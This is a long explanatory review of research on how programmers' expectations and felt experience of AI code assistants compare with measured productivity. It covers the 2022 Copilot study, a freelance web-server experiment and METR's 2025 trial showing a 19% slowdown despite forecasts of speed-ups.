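# Expectation and Experience in Programmers' Use of AI Code Assistants

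## What do AI code assistants do, and what is being compared?

An AI code assistant is a tool, built on a language model, that writes or changes code at a programmer's request or as the programmer types. Copilot was the first to reach a mass audience. GitHub (2021), a company that hosts software projects, launched it as a preview in June of that year. Since then, researchers have asked programmers how much such tools help them, timed their work and tested the code. The programmers' answers often differ from what the researchers measured.

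By late 2026, AI code assistants are in routine use. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a yearly developer survey. Its summary, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The survey mostly describes people who have already taken up AI. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the question about trust ticked the box for being unsure or not using AI tools.

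Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI to write code much more than most companies do. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as summarised in the Infobae article *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). In February 2025, Claude's share of the company's production code was in the low single digits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The prospectus does not define "contribution", which might mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also puts the daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 average, but this figure does not measure how much time was saved.

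### How a model produces code

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets, operators and runs of blank space. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. For a code assistant, the text so far is the code the programmer is working on, including variable names and any comments in English.

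The probabilities come from training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants ran the first Copilot. OpenAI trained Codex to predict the next token, using 159 gigabytes of Python from public GitHub projects. Neither this training nor generating code token by token involves running the program. The output therefore tends to look like a competent person's work, with sensible names and the usual idioms, whether or not it works.

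For example, Chen and colleagues asked Codex for a function that takes four numbers, w, x, y and z, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex wrote code that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from x, multiplies z by w, and returns only that last product. It never subtracted 4 from w, and x and y don't affect the result. Yet each line is valid Python and looks like a step towards the goal. The team also found that when the code Codex had to continue contained subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt included an instruction to write correctly, as one would expect from a model that imitates what it is given.

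The Codex team tried scoring programs with BLEU, which measures textual overlap with a known solution, but found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. So they judged the code with tests, each of which runs a program on an input with a known answer and compares the output to that answer. On 164 small hand-written problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt.

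On tasks that ask an AI model to fix a reported fault in a real software project, the best score rose from 1.96% in late 2023 to above 70% in May 2025, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026). Models now make fewer errors, but their faulty code can still look correct.

### One small job, three forms of tool

A programmer who runs a family-history website might want it to reject impossible birth dates. To do that, the site needs code that identifies leap years.

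With completion, the form Copilot took in 2021, she types the first line of a function, `def is_leap_year(year):`, and the assistant shows a suggestion for the next: `return year % 4 == 0`. In words, a year is a leap year if dividing it by four leaves no remainder. She presses Tab to accept or Esc to reject. The suggestion is right for every year from 1901 to 2099. It is wrong for 1900, because a century year counts only if 400 divides it, and a family-history site is full of people born around 1900. She might write two tests, one expecting "yes" for 2024 and one expecting "no" for 2023. Both pass. A test for 1900 would fail, but somebody has to think of it. (Current models are unlikely to trip over leap years. The same thing happens with rules that are less well known.)

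Chat assistants came into wide use with ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer describes the function in a sentence and gets back code with an explanation. She can then ask how the code handles the year 1900, or paste in an error message. She still has to copy the code into the right file and run it herself. Quispe and Xu point out that none of the assistants in common use by mid-2023 could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted.

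A programmer tells an agent that the site accepts 29 February 1900 as a birth date and asks it to fix the bug. The agent searches the project, reads the relevant files, edits the function, adds a test and runs all the tests. If something fails, it reads the error and tries again. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) likens this to a human programmer's edit-run-debug cycle and dates the milestone to 2024, citing the product Devin and the academic system SWE-agent. Quispe and Xu date agents' arrival in the mass market to between November 2024 and May 2025.

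When the work is done, the agent can open a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that shows which lines were added and removed. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request, asks for corrections if needed, and approves it before the change goes in. Teams reviewed pull requests long before AI, and they can review code that began as a completion or a chat answer in the same way. With an agent, though, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. Suppose the site also calculates leap years in its calendar page, and the agent has fixed the calculation in only one of the two places. The tests pass and the changed lines are correct, so to catch the fault, the reviewer has to know about a file that the pull request doesn't show.

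*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues counted more than 456,000 pull requests opened by five agents over six months, in more than 61,000 projects.

Writers divide this history differently. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) treats chat as a separate generation. Quispe and Xu group it with completion because in both cases the programmer must place and run the code herself, whereas an agent operates the computer while she specifies the task and checks the result. Their division is more useful for judging what people know about their tools, because someone who places and runs each piece of code has at least had it in front of her. Brand names don't reliably identify the kind of tool. Copilot has since gained an agent mode, and the editor Cursor grew from a chat assistant into an agent, as *Agentic Education* (2026) recounts, so a finding about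 "Copilot" from 2022 concerns a different kind of tool from today's Copilot.

### Forecast, feeling and clock

People often confuse three quantities that appear in the studies. The forecast is what a programmer says before the work about how much the tool will help. The felt effect is what the programmer says afterwards about how much it helped. The measured effect is the difference in time, success or quality that researchers find between work done with the tool and work done without it.

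The simplest common scale for time is the time change, which is time with AI divided by time without it, minus one. A job that takes 60 minutes by hand and 48 with an assistant has a time change of 48/60 − 1, or −20%. Negative means faster and positive means slower. The same −20% lets a programmer finish 25% more jobs in a day (60/48 = 1.25), and people can call either figure the speed-up.

Suppose she had predicted −40% for that job and, looking back, would put it at −30%. Her forecast is then 20 percentage points from the measurement, and her later estimate is 10 points from it. A poor forecast is unsurprising from someone who has read the advertising and hardly used the tool, and a few weeks of work ought to correct it. An error in the later estimate is more surprising, because she has done the job by then. It also does more lasting damage if people base their next forecast on how the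 last job felt, because the error carries over and more practice won't necessarily remove it.

One can also compare the time programmers expect a tool to save with the time they feel it saved, which is what "expectation and experience" means in everyday speech. This comparison shows whether the tool disappointed them, but not whether it worked. A programmer who predicts a 30% reduction in task time and feels a 30% reduction will be satisfied even if the measured time didn't fall.

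In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people, nearly all students, do one short task with Copilot and another with an ordinary completion tool. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 called Copilot more helpful, but the difference in average completion time was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the surveys came after the tasks, the study compares participants' impressions with measured times and, despite its title, has no record of what they expected beforehand. The mismatch does not prove that the 23 were wrong, because a measurement can contradict an impression only if both are about the same thing. A tool can be helpful by sparing people a dull web search without saving them any time.

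An assistant's effect is also hard to measure because nobody can do the same job twice with a fresh mind, once with the assistant and once without. Researchers instead compare many people or many jobs, ideally assigning the AI at random, and calculate an average effect. A programmer judging her own work has no such comparison, so her sense of the effect is always partly a guess about how long the work would otherwise have taken.

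### Trust and reliance

Programmers may misjudge the code itself as well as time. Studies of how they judge the code borrow terms from older research on autopilots and control rooms. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed that research and distinguished two ideas that many writers had confused: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as a person's attitude that a machine or someone else will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust in a code assistant is the programmer's attitude, stated or felt, that she can depend on its output. Reliance is accepting and using the code, with or without checking it.

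Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system but doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Conversely, a programmer with a low opinion of an assistant might still accept its suggestion to finish work for the day. Surveys of trust therefore can't replace observation of what programmers do. Of those who answered Stack Overflow's question, 48% said they trust AI output if they can easily verify it. This figure measures an attitude, while the number who do verify the output is a matter of reliance.

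People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse", and said that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. "Misuse" of AI now usually suggests a malicious user, so "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are safer terms. For code, over-reliance means accepting wrong output, such as the leap-year line on a site with births in 1900. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing correct output. For example, a programmer might delete the full leap-year rule, with its exceptions for years divisible by 100 and 400, because it looks too complicated, and then write her own, which wastes her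 time if the original was correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's output in place of one's own checking. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University policy research centre, links it to harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a programmer without this bias can also read a suggestion closely, test it and still accept wrong code because they missed the fault. *Programming by Chat* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, "vibe coding", as accepting AI-generated code without reading the changes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named the practice in February 2025.

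In 2021, when their model still failed most of its test problems at the first attempt, Chen and colleagues expected automation bias to become harder to guard against as models improved. A likely reason is that finding errors keeps programmers in the habit of checking. If a tool is wrong half the time, about every other check finds an error. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, a careful programmer will on average do ninety-nine checks that find nothing for each one that finds an error.

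## What did the 2022 Copilot study find?

When Vaithilingam and colleagues tested Copilot, finding errors was still a routine part of using it. They wanted to know whether programmers notice the faults in code that is almost right, and whether they then repair the code or throw it away.

The researchers recruited 24 people through mailing lists at two research universities: ten undergraduates, five master's students, eight doctoral students and one software engineer. All but one had programmed for at least two years, and nine had programmed for more than five.

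Each participant did one Python task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, the completion tool built into the editor Visual Studio Code. IntelliSense lists single tokens that would be valid at the cursor, such as the name of a function, whereas Copilot could write many lines at once. Participants could search the web in both conditions, so the study compares Copilot with the older habit of finding an example online and adapting it, rather than with programming unaided.

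The easy task was to read a table from a file, delete its first and last columns and save the result. The medium task was to collect the addresses of all the links on a web page. The hard task was to draw a scatter plot of shampoo sales with a given size, title and date format. Participants had 20 minutes for each task. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and tools across participants, and eight people attempted each task with each tool.

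Balancing makes the group averages fair, but it doesn't help an individual participant judge the tools. Someone who edited the table with Copilot and drew the plot with IntelliSense might well have been impressed by Copilot whatever its merits.

### Preference and performance

Nineteen of the 24 participants said they preferred Copilot to IntelliSense, and 23 found it more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the helpfulness of Copilot's code 6.16 on average, against 4.45 for IntelliSense, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). They liked having a starting point instead of a blank file, even when the code was wrong, and they liked not having to search the web as much. Copilot wrote almost all the code for four participants' tasks.

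Participants did no better with Copilot than with IntelliSense. Five Copilot sessions failed, two on the medium task and three on the hard one, compared with two IntelliSense sessions, both on the hard task. Those who finished took about a minute less on average with Copilot. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value for the time difference was 0.53, so if the two tools were equally fast, about half of all such studies would show a gap at least this large by chance.

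Only ten participants felt more confident about Copilot's code than about IntelliSense's suggestions, so at least nine of the 19 who preferred Copilot were no more confident in its code.

### Reworking the times

The researchers published the time of every finished session, and the six IntelliSense times for the hard task average 15:12 (minutes and seconds). The paper reports 13:36, which is the average without a session of 23:13. The same omission lowers the overall IntelliSense average from 10:58 to 10:23. Including that session increases Copilot's lead in average time from 65 seconds to 100.

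A larger problem biases the comparison in Copilot's favour. The average times exclude unfinished sessions, and Copilot had more of those, so its average leaves out more of the slowest attempts. A simple remedy is to count each unfinished session as 20 minutes.

| Task | IntelliSense, finished only | Copilot, finished only | IntelliSense, all sessions | Copilot, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
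| Easy | 7:01 | 6:11 | 7:01 | 6:11 |
| Medium | 11:44 | 11:56 | 11:44 | 13:57 |
| Hard | 15:12 | 11:06 | 16:24 | 14:26 |
| All three | 10:58 | 9:18 | 11:43 | 11:31 |

Counting unfinished tasks as 20 minutes reduces Copilot's time advantage to 12 seconds, or about 2%. Even that may overstate the advantage, because those tasks would have taken about 20 minutes or more to finish.

The researchers also counted three sessions that ran past the 20-minute limit as completed, two with IntelliSense and one with Copilot. Under a strict limit, there would be six failures with Copilot and four with IntelliSense, and the averages would be 11:31 and 11:28, making Copilot three seconds slower. The median is the same whatever times are assigned to the unfinished sessions, as long as they are slower than the middle of the group. It is about 11:07 with Copilot and 11:43 with IntelliSense.

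Individual times varied so widely that none of these differences means much. On the easy task, seven of the eight Copilot users finished in under eight minutes and the eighth took 20:12, which alone raised the average by two minutes. If the 48 sessions are treated as independent and unfinished ones are counted as 20 minutes, a rough 95% range for the true difference runs from three and a half minutes slower with Copilot to four minutes faster, so the data fit a saving of a third or a slowdown of nearly that size. The study doesn't rule out a time saving, but it does show that 24 people could strongly favour a tool without a large, consistent gain in speed to explain it.

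### What went wrong in use

Vaithilingam and colleagues think that Copilot users got their code sooner but lost the time they had saved to debugging. Three of the five Copilot failures began with incorrect code that it generated. The other two came from inexperience with the editor's debugging features and with the Python libraries (collections of ready-made code for tasks such as plotting). Inexperience with a plotting library also explains both IntelliSense failures.

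Twelve participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand and change. When Copilot makes a long suggestion, programmers have to stop writing to read it, and to debug it if it is faulty. Code copied from Stack Overflow can be just as unfamiliar, but it usually comes with an explanation, alternative answers and other people's objections, whereas Copilot in 2022 gave one suggestion without explaining it.

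Some participants dealt with this by not reading closely. The researchers saw eight instances of over-reliance. One participant, P8, accepted a suggestion, saying, "I guess I will take its word." Another, P20, wasn't sure what some code did and decided to work it out later. Checking later can take more work than checking at once, because the programmer may have built other code on top of a fault by the time it shows up. Several participants had to debug code they had accepted earlier.

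P20 also provides the clearest case of a failed repair. The task was to collect the links from a web page. In HTML, the language web pages are written in, a link looks like `<a href="page.html">`. A programmer can extract the addresses with a parser, a ready-made tool that reads the structure of the page and can list every link, or with a regular expression, a pattern matched against the raw text. Copilot suggested a regular expression.

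Patterns like this are easy to start but very hard to get right. For instance, `href="(.*?)"` captures the text between the double quotation marks after `href=`. It finds the link above but misses the same link written with single quotation marks, which is also valid HTML. It also matches `<link href="style.css">`, which points to a style sheet and isn't a clickable link. Each correction to the pattern handles one more case but leaves others unhandled.

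P20 saw that the suggested code was wrong but kept it, and was still trying to fix the expression when the 20 minutes ran out. All eight people who did this task with IntelliSense finished, the slowest in 16 minutes 28 seconds, so starting again with a parser would probably have been quicker. In all three failures that began with bad suggestions, Vaithilingam and colleagues saw that participants recognised the errors but underestimated how much work it would take to remove them.

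Twelve participants tried to repair faulty suggestions, though five of them would do so only if the code was easy to read. Repair was hard because they hadn't written the code and had no hunch about where the fault was. Seven others said they would discard the whole suggestion and write their own. P1 did this with a complete, partly working function because parts of it made no sense to P1. Discarding would have been the better choice for P20, although it can look like under-reliance because it may throw out good lines with the bad.

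To address these problems, the researchers proposed that assistants explain their code in inline comments, highlight the parts where the model's confidence is lower, and generate tests and test data. They also proposed that assistants let programmers compare several suggestions with examples from the web and help them split up large tasks. Three of the five people who finished the hard task with Copilot had split it up themselves, writing a separate prompt for each step.

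### Does the title fit?

Vaithilingam and colleagues said they set out to study programmers' "expectations, coping strategies, and needs". Their results cover coping strategies and needs but not expectations, because they surveyed participants only after the tasks. A trial published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did collect forecasts.

The study also has little evidence of how much time participants felt Copilot saved them. Seven volunteered that it can save time, but nobody was required to say how many minutes it had saved on the task they had just done. P4's comment that it "will likely save me much more time" was a prediction about future work, made after a single trial. The study does provide good evidence of a gap between participants' preference for Copilot and their performance with it.

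The 2022 study detected no time saving from Copilot, but with its sample it could easily have missed one. Later writers have sometimes stated the result more firmly. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novices using Copilot, says that the 2022 participants did not save time but mostly preferred Copilot, citing time saving as a benefit.

The tasks also limit how far the result generalizes. Participants wrote small programs from scratch, all in one language. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) included work on existing code and used several languages, which is closer to what professionals do.

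### The study before Copilot

The three tasks came from *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), an experiment in which Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig tested an add-on they had built for PyCharm, a Python editor. The programmer typed a request in English, and the add-on listed up to seven snippets from a code-generating model and seven from Stack Overflow. The 31 participants included 12 software engineers and 11 computer science students. Most did eight of the 14 tasks, four with the add-on and four without. The original shampoo plot was harder than the 2022 version because participants also had to fill in missing dates, set three font sizes and colour the points purple.

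Xu and colleagues recorded their own prediction that programmers would finish faster with the add-on and do no worse. They found no significant difference in time or correctness. After adjusting for experience, task and person, they estimated that programmers took 16 seconds longer per task with the add-on, with a standard error of 196 seconds, so the true effect could have been a slowdown or a speedup of several minutes. They graded the programs without knowing which tool the programmer had used, and the median score was 7 out of 10 with the add-on and 6 without it.

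Participants were lukewarm overall. Fifteen had a neutral experience, 15 a positive one and one a somewhat negative one. These results may overstate how much people liked the add-on, because the researchers had dropped eight people who never used it despite being told to.

Some of the trouble came from the requests themselves. One of the researchers, an experienced Python programmer, tried to write the code requested in 50 of them. The wording alone was enough for 20, and the number rose to 34 when the researcher could also see the file the participant had been editing. Copilot already had this context because it continued the code in the file, but the researchers who tested it in 2022 observed that a small change to a comment could produce very different code.

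Vaithilingam and colleagues had reason to think the 2021 result wouldn't hold for Copilot, whose model was far more accurate. Neither study detected a time saving, but participants viewed the assistant much more favorably in 2022. The two surveys asked different questions, so the change can't be quantified. Still, better suggestions seem to have won programmers over before anyone could show that the suggestions helped them work faster on tasks like these.

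### What has changed since

Both studies tested tools that are no longer available. OpenAI announced the end of the original Codex in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Copilot's completions later ran on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which GitHub replaced in March 2025, according to its *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025). By May 2026 the default model for business customers was GPT-5.3-Codex, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). The failure rate of the Copilot that the 24 participants tried therefore can't be used to judge current models.

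Participants in the 2022 study liked a tool that didn't measurably speed them up, and a larger study also found a mismatch between liking and performance. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 people, mostly students, solve short problems with one of seven models or with none. Without a model, a task took 400 seconds on average. People with CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, though that difference could be chance, and people with the smaller and weaker CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. Yet participants rated the larger model as less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 against 4.19, even though it probably helped them more. They complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat answers came slowly.

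Students using a newer version of Copilot also worried about understanding its suggestions. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues, 2025), ten undergraduates extended an unfamiliar web application. They finished 35% faster with Copilot, but said they worried about not understanding how or why its suggestions worked. All ten did the Copilot task after practising on the same application without it, so some of the gain may be due to familiarity.

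Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. Some worked with an agent that edited their files, and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, so a measured gain supported their preference for the agent. But they scored much lower on questions about their own code, and they preferred the agent despite knowing that they understood the code less well. When they then had to extend the program with only the chatbot's help, they did little better than the chatbot group.

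Their data also suggest caution about inline comments, one of the 2022 proposals. Among the 27 agent users, those whose code had a higher share of comment lines tended to understand it less. This is only a correlation in a small sample, and several participants said that comments helped them find where to add a feature. One of them added that they still found the code as a whole much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed it.

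## What happened when programmers' forecasts were checked against the clock?

Vaithilingam and colleagues had only 24 participants, too few to tell whether Copilot saved time. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger experiment, run in May and June 2022, just before GitHub released Copilot to the general public. Programmers with Copilot wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time than programmers without it.

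### A web server in 71 minutes

The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and picked 45 of them at random to use Copilot, after a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without Copilot but could search the web. Everyone wrote the same JavaScript program, which had to read the text of a browser's request and return either the right file or the right error code. The clock started when a participant opened the assignment and stopped when the program passed twelve tests, which participants could read but not change. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing in half an hour or less to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

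Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the follow-up survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The 95% interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot very probably helped, but the saving could be anywhere from modest to very large.

Two of the four authors worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot, one at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, and one at MIT. Random assignment and automatic timing made it hard for them to bias the result once the experiment was running, but they chose the task, which was to write a small web server. Such servers are common in public code, so the model's training data probably included many similar programs. Participants also had almost no existing code to understand, and they could tell from the tests exactly when they were done.

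*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of research on AI-assisted programming, identifies the figure from that one exercise as the most-repeated productivity number in the material it covers. It adds that a later field experiment in three organisations found a figure about half as large.

### Did the programmers underestimate Copilot?

Afterwards, Peng and colleagues asked the Copilot users how much the tool had raised their productivity. The average answer was 35%, which the researchers called an underestimate. Lobentanzer (2026) repeats this interpretation in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. If it is right, programmers sometimes underestimate how much the tool helps them.

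The evidence that participants underestimated the time saved is weak. Their estimate of 35% falls inside the confidence interval of 21% to 89%, so they may have been right on average and the measured 55.8% too high. It is also unclear what they meant by 35%. If they meant 35% more output per hour, that corresponds to 26% less time (1 − 1/1.35), which is also inside the interval.

The other group's answers raise a further doubt. The researchers showed them the one-minute video and asked how much Copilot would have helped, and they also said 35% on average. Their answer is close to a forecast, since they hadn't used the tool on the task, while the Copilot users were reporting an effect they had felt. An hour or so of real use seems to have made no difference to the average estimate.

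Participants who used Copilot did value it more. The highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about its release averaged $27.25, compared with $16.91 for the other participants. As in the study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people could like the tool more without knowing any better how it affected their speed.

### The METR trial

In July 2025 METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the experiment that now dominates discussion of this subject. Developers gave a forecast for every task before the work began and a retrospective estimate at the end.

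The study's 16 participants were experienced contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the language Haskell. On average, a project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the participant had worked on it for five years. Participants often knew where a fault was likely to be before they opened a file.

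Each programmer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR asked them to split big jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After they had recorded both forecasts, METR decided by the equivalent of a coin flip whether they could use AI on the task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

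On tasks where METR allowed AI, participants could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how many minutes of active work each task took, including any changes reviewers requested.

The programmers made their forecasts before anyone knew which tasks would be the AI tasks, so they could not give those tasks more generous forecasts. The tasks were also fixed in advance, which avoids a problem with some earlier field experiments that counted lines of code or pull requests. An assistant can raise those counts by writing wordier code or by encouraging people to submit the same work in smaller pieces.

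Earlier trials, including the one with the web server, gave programmers a fixed, artificial task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) describes another, in which 96 Google engineers did an assigned piece of work with or without three AI features. Becker and colleagues give its result as 21% faster with AI. In their own trial, participants did the work they would otherwise have been doing that week.

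### Forecast 76 minutes, actual 119

Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought AI had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It told them about the study's design, the projects and the participants' experience with AI tools, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. Their forecasts were further off than the programmers'.

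For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the percentages work out as follows:

| | Time change | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' felt effect | −20% | 80 |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 |

A programmer who relied on the forecast would have allowed 76 minutes for a task that took 119. She would have finished 43 minutes late, taking about 57% longer than planned. Even after doing the work, she would have underestimated the time it took by 39 minutes, only four minutes less than her original error.

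The programmers' retrospective estimates of AI's effect rest on less data than their forecasts. They made two forecasts for each task, but in the exit survey they gave a single number for all the tasks, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after the last task, so some participants may have been summarising work they only partly remembered. People who choose tools based on experience usually have no better evidence than this kind of recollection.

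### How METR arrived at 19%

The simplest calculation, dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it, gives a slowdown of 34%, nearly double the published figure. Most of the difference arises because random assignment happened to put somewhat bigger tasks in the group where AI was allowed. Programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average *without* AI, against 106 for the others. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but it makes the slowdown from AI look larger than it was.

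METR corrected for this with a regression, an equation fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, and AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of the task's size. The constants α and δ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and ε is the unexplained variation. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that have the same forecast, so e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

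The forecasts can serve this purpose even though the programmers were wrong about AI, because F is their forecast for working *without* it. They also made that forecast before the coin flip, so the result of the flip couldn't have influenced it.

Task size explains only part of the gap between 34% and 19%. The AI tasks were about 9% bigger, and 1.34/1.09 is 1.23, which still leaves a slowdown of 23%. Much of the rest probably comes from the use of logarithms, because long tasks count for more in a total than in an average of logs. Suppose AI makes no difference to a one-hour task but stretches a four-hour task to six hours. The total rises from five hours to seven, or 40%. On a log scale, however, the two tasks count equally, and the average slowdown is 22% (the square root of 1 × 1.5, minus one).

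*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the data METR released, exactly reproduces METR's estimate of an 18.8% slowdown, but also finds that AI increased the programmers' total hours by 24%. The first figure better describes a typical task, and the second is what an employer paying by the hour would notice.

In the same reanalysis, the slowdown is on the edge of statistical significance. With a method suited to small groups, which repeats the calculation leaving out one programmer at a time, the interval runs from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, so it just includes zero. It's therefore possible, though unlikely, that AI made no difference to these programmers' speed. A 20% speedup is much less plausible, because it lies far outside both intervals.

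In a note about how it presented the trial, METR said it had considered a headline about programmers overestimating the speed-up, partly because that finding seemed more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. It led with the slowdown because it had measured one and didn't want to soften an awkward result.

### Which forecast was wrong?

The programmers generally had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

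The programmers' forecasts of time savings were too high throughout, but they had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more. On the other tasks, the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

METR's participants spent about two hours per task overall. Given that average and the raw ratio of 1.34, tasks must have taken roughly 101 minutes without AI and 135 with it. The programmers had forecast 106 and 87 minutes for the same two sets of tasks. On average, they overestimated the time for unaided work by about five minutes and underestimated the time for work with AI by about three quarters of an hour.

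People make a similar mistake outside programming. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take them 43 seconds with AI, but they took 86. The researchers found this illusion of speed only for work with AI. Most people have years of practice at judging how long their own work takes, but much less at judging how long it takes them to get a machine to do it.

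### Where the time went

METR paid people to watch 143 hours of the programmers' screen recordings and label each activity to within about ten seconds. After discarding broken recordings, cases of cheating and recordings that didn't match the reported time, it had 84 hours left, covering 74 tasks.

When AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, which together come to about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task.

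These shares don't fully account for the slowdown. The researchers told Newman (*Not So Fast*, 2025) that they started with short recordings because those were cheaper to label, and that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns were never labelled. The labelled recordings show what kinds of work AI added, but not what went wrong in the worst cases.

Becker and colleagues then considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed and six probably didn't, and left the other ten open. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the five are best treated as informed guesses.

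One of them is the unreliability of the output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations in Cursor. Even a rejected generation takes time, because somebody has to prompt for it, wait for it and read it before rejecting it. One participant "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. All the participants said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

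Three more explanations concern the participants and their projects. The participants knew their code very well, which left the AI less to contribute, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they rated as most familiar. The projects were large and complex, and participants described how the AI made edits in the wrong place or broke something elsewhere. Much of what a programmer needed to know had also never been written down. One participant explained that the team knew they had to keep a particular line because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, but the model had no access to that information.

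By contrast, participants found AI useful for unfamiliar work. One was using Git hooks for the first time. These are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to the project's history. The participant estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI, though this was an impression rather than a measured difference.

The fifth explanation is the programmers' optimism about AI. METR allowed them to use AI on some tasks but didn't require it. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the measured effect would have been near zero. The 19% slowdown implies that they kept using AI when it wasn't helping, and a mistaken belief that it made them faster would explain why.

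Another reason could be that the work feels faster because it is less tiring and leaves room to do other things or let the mind wander, as Goedecke suggests in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. A programmer might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier, but participants were asked about time, and their answers were wrong.

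### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 participants, but its evidence is stronger than that number suggests because they all worked both with and without AI, on about 15 tasks each. A group of unusually slow programmers therefore couldn't have produced the result. Three quarters of the participants were slower with AI. The design can't show that another 16 would react to the tools in the same way, and the wider interval in *Counting the Bandages* reflects this uncertainty.

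The programmers reported their own times, which could also have been wrong, so METR compared their reports with the lengths of the screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the reported times and 25% using the recordings. About 12% of the tasks hadn't been through code review when the trial ended, and METR had to estimate how long later corrections would take. Even when it added an hour of corrections to every such task in one group and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

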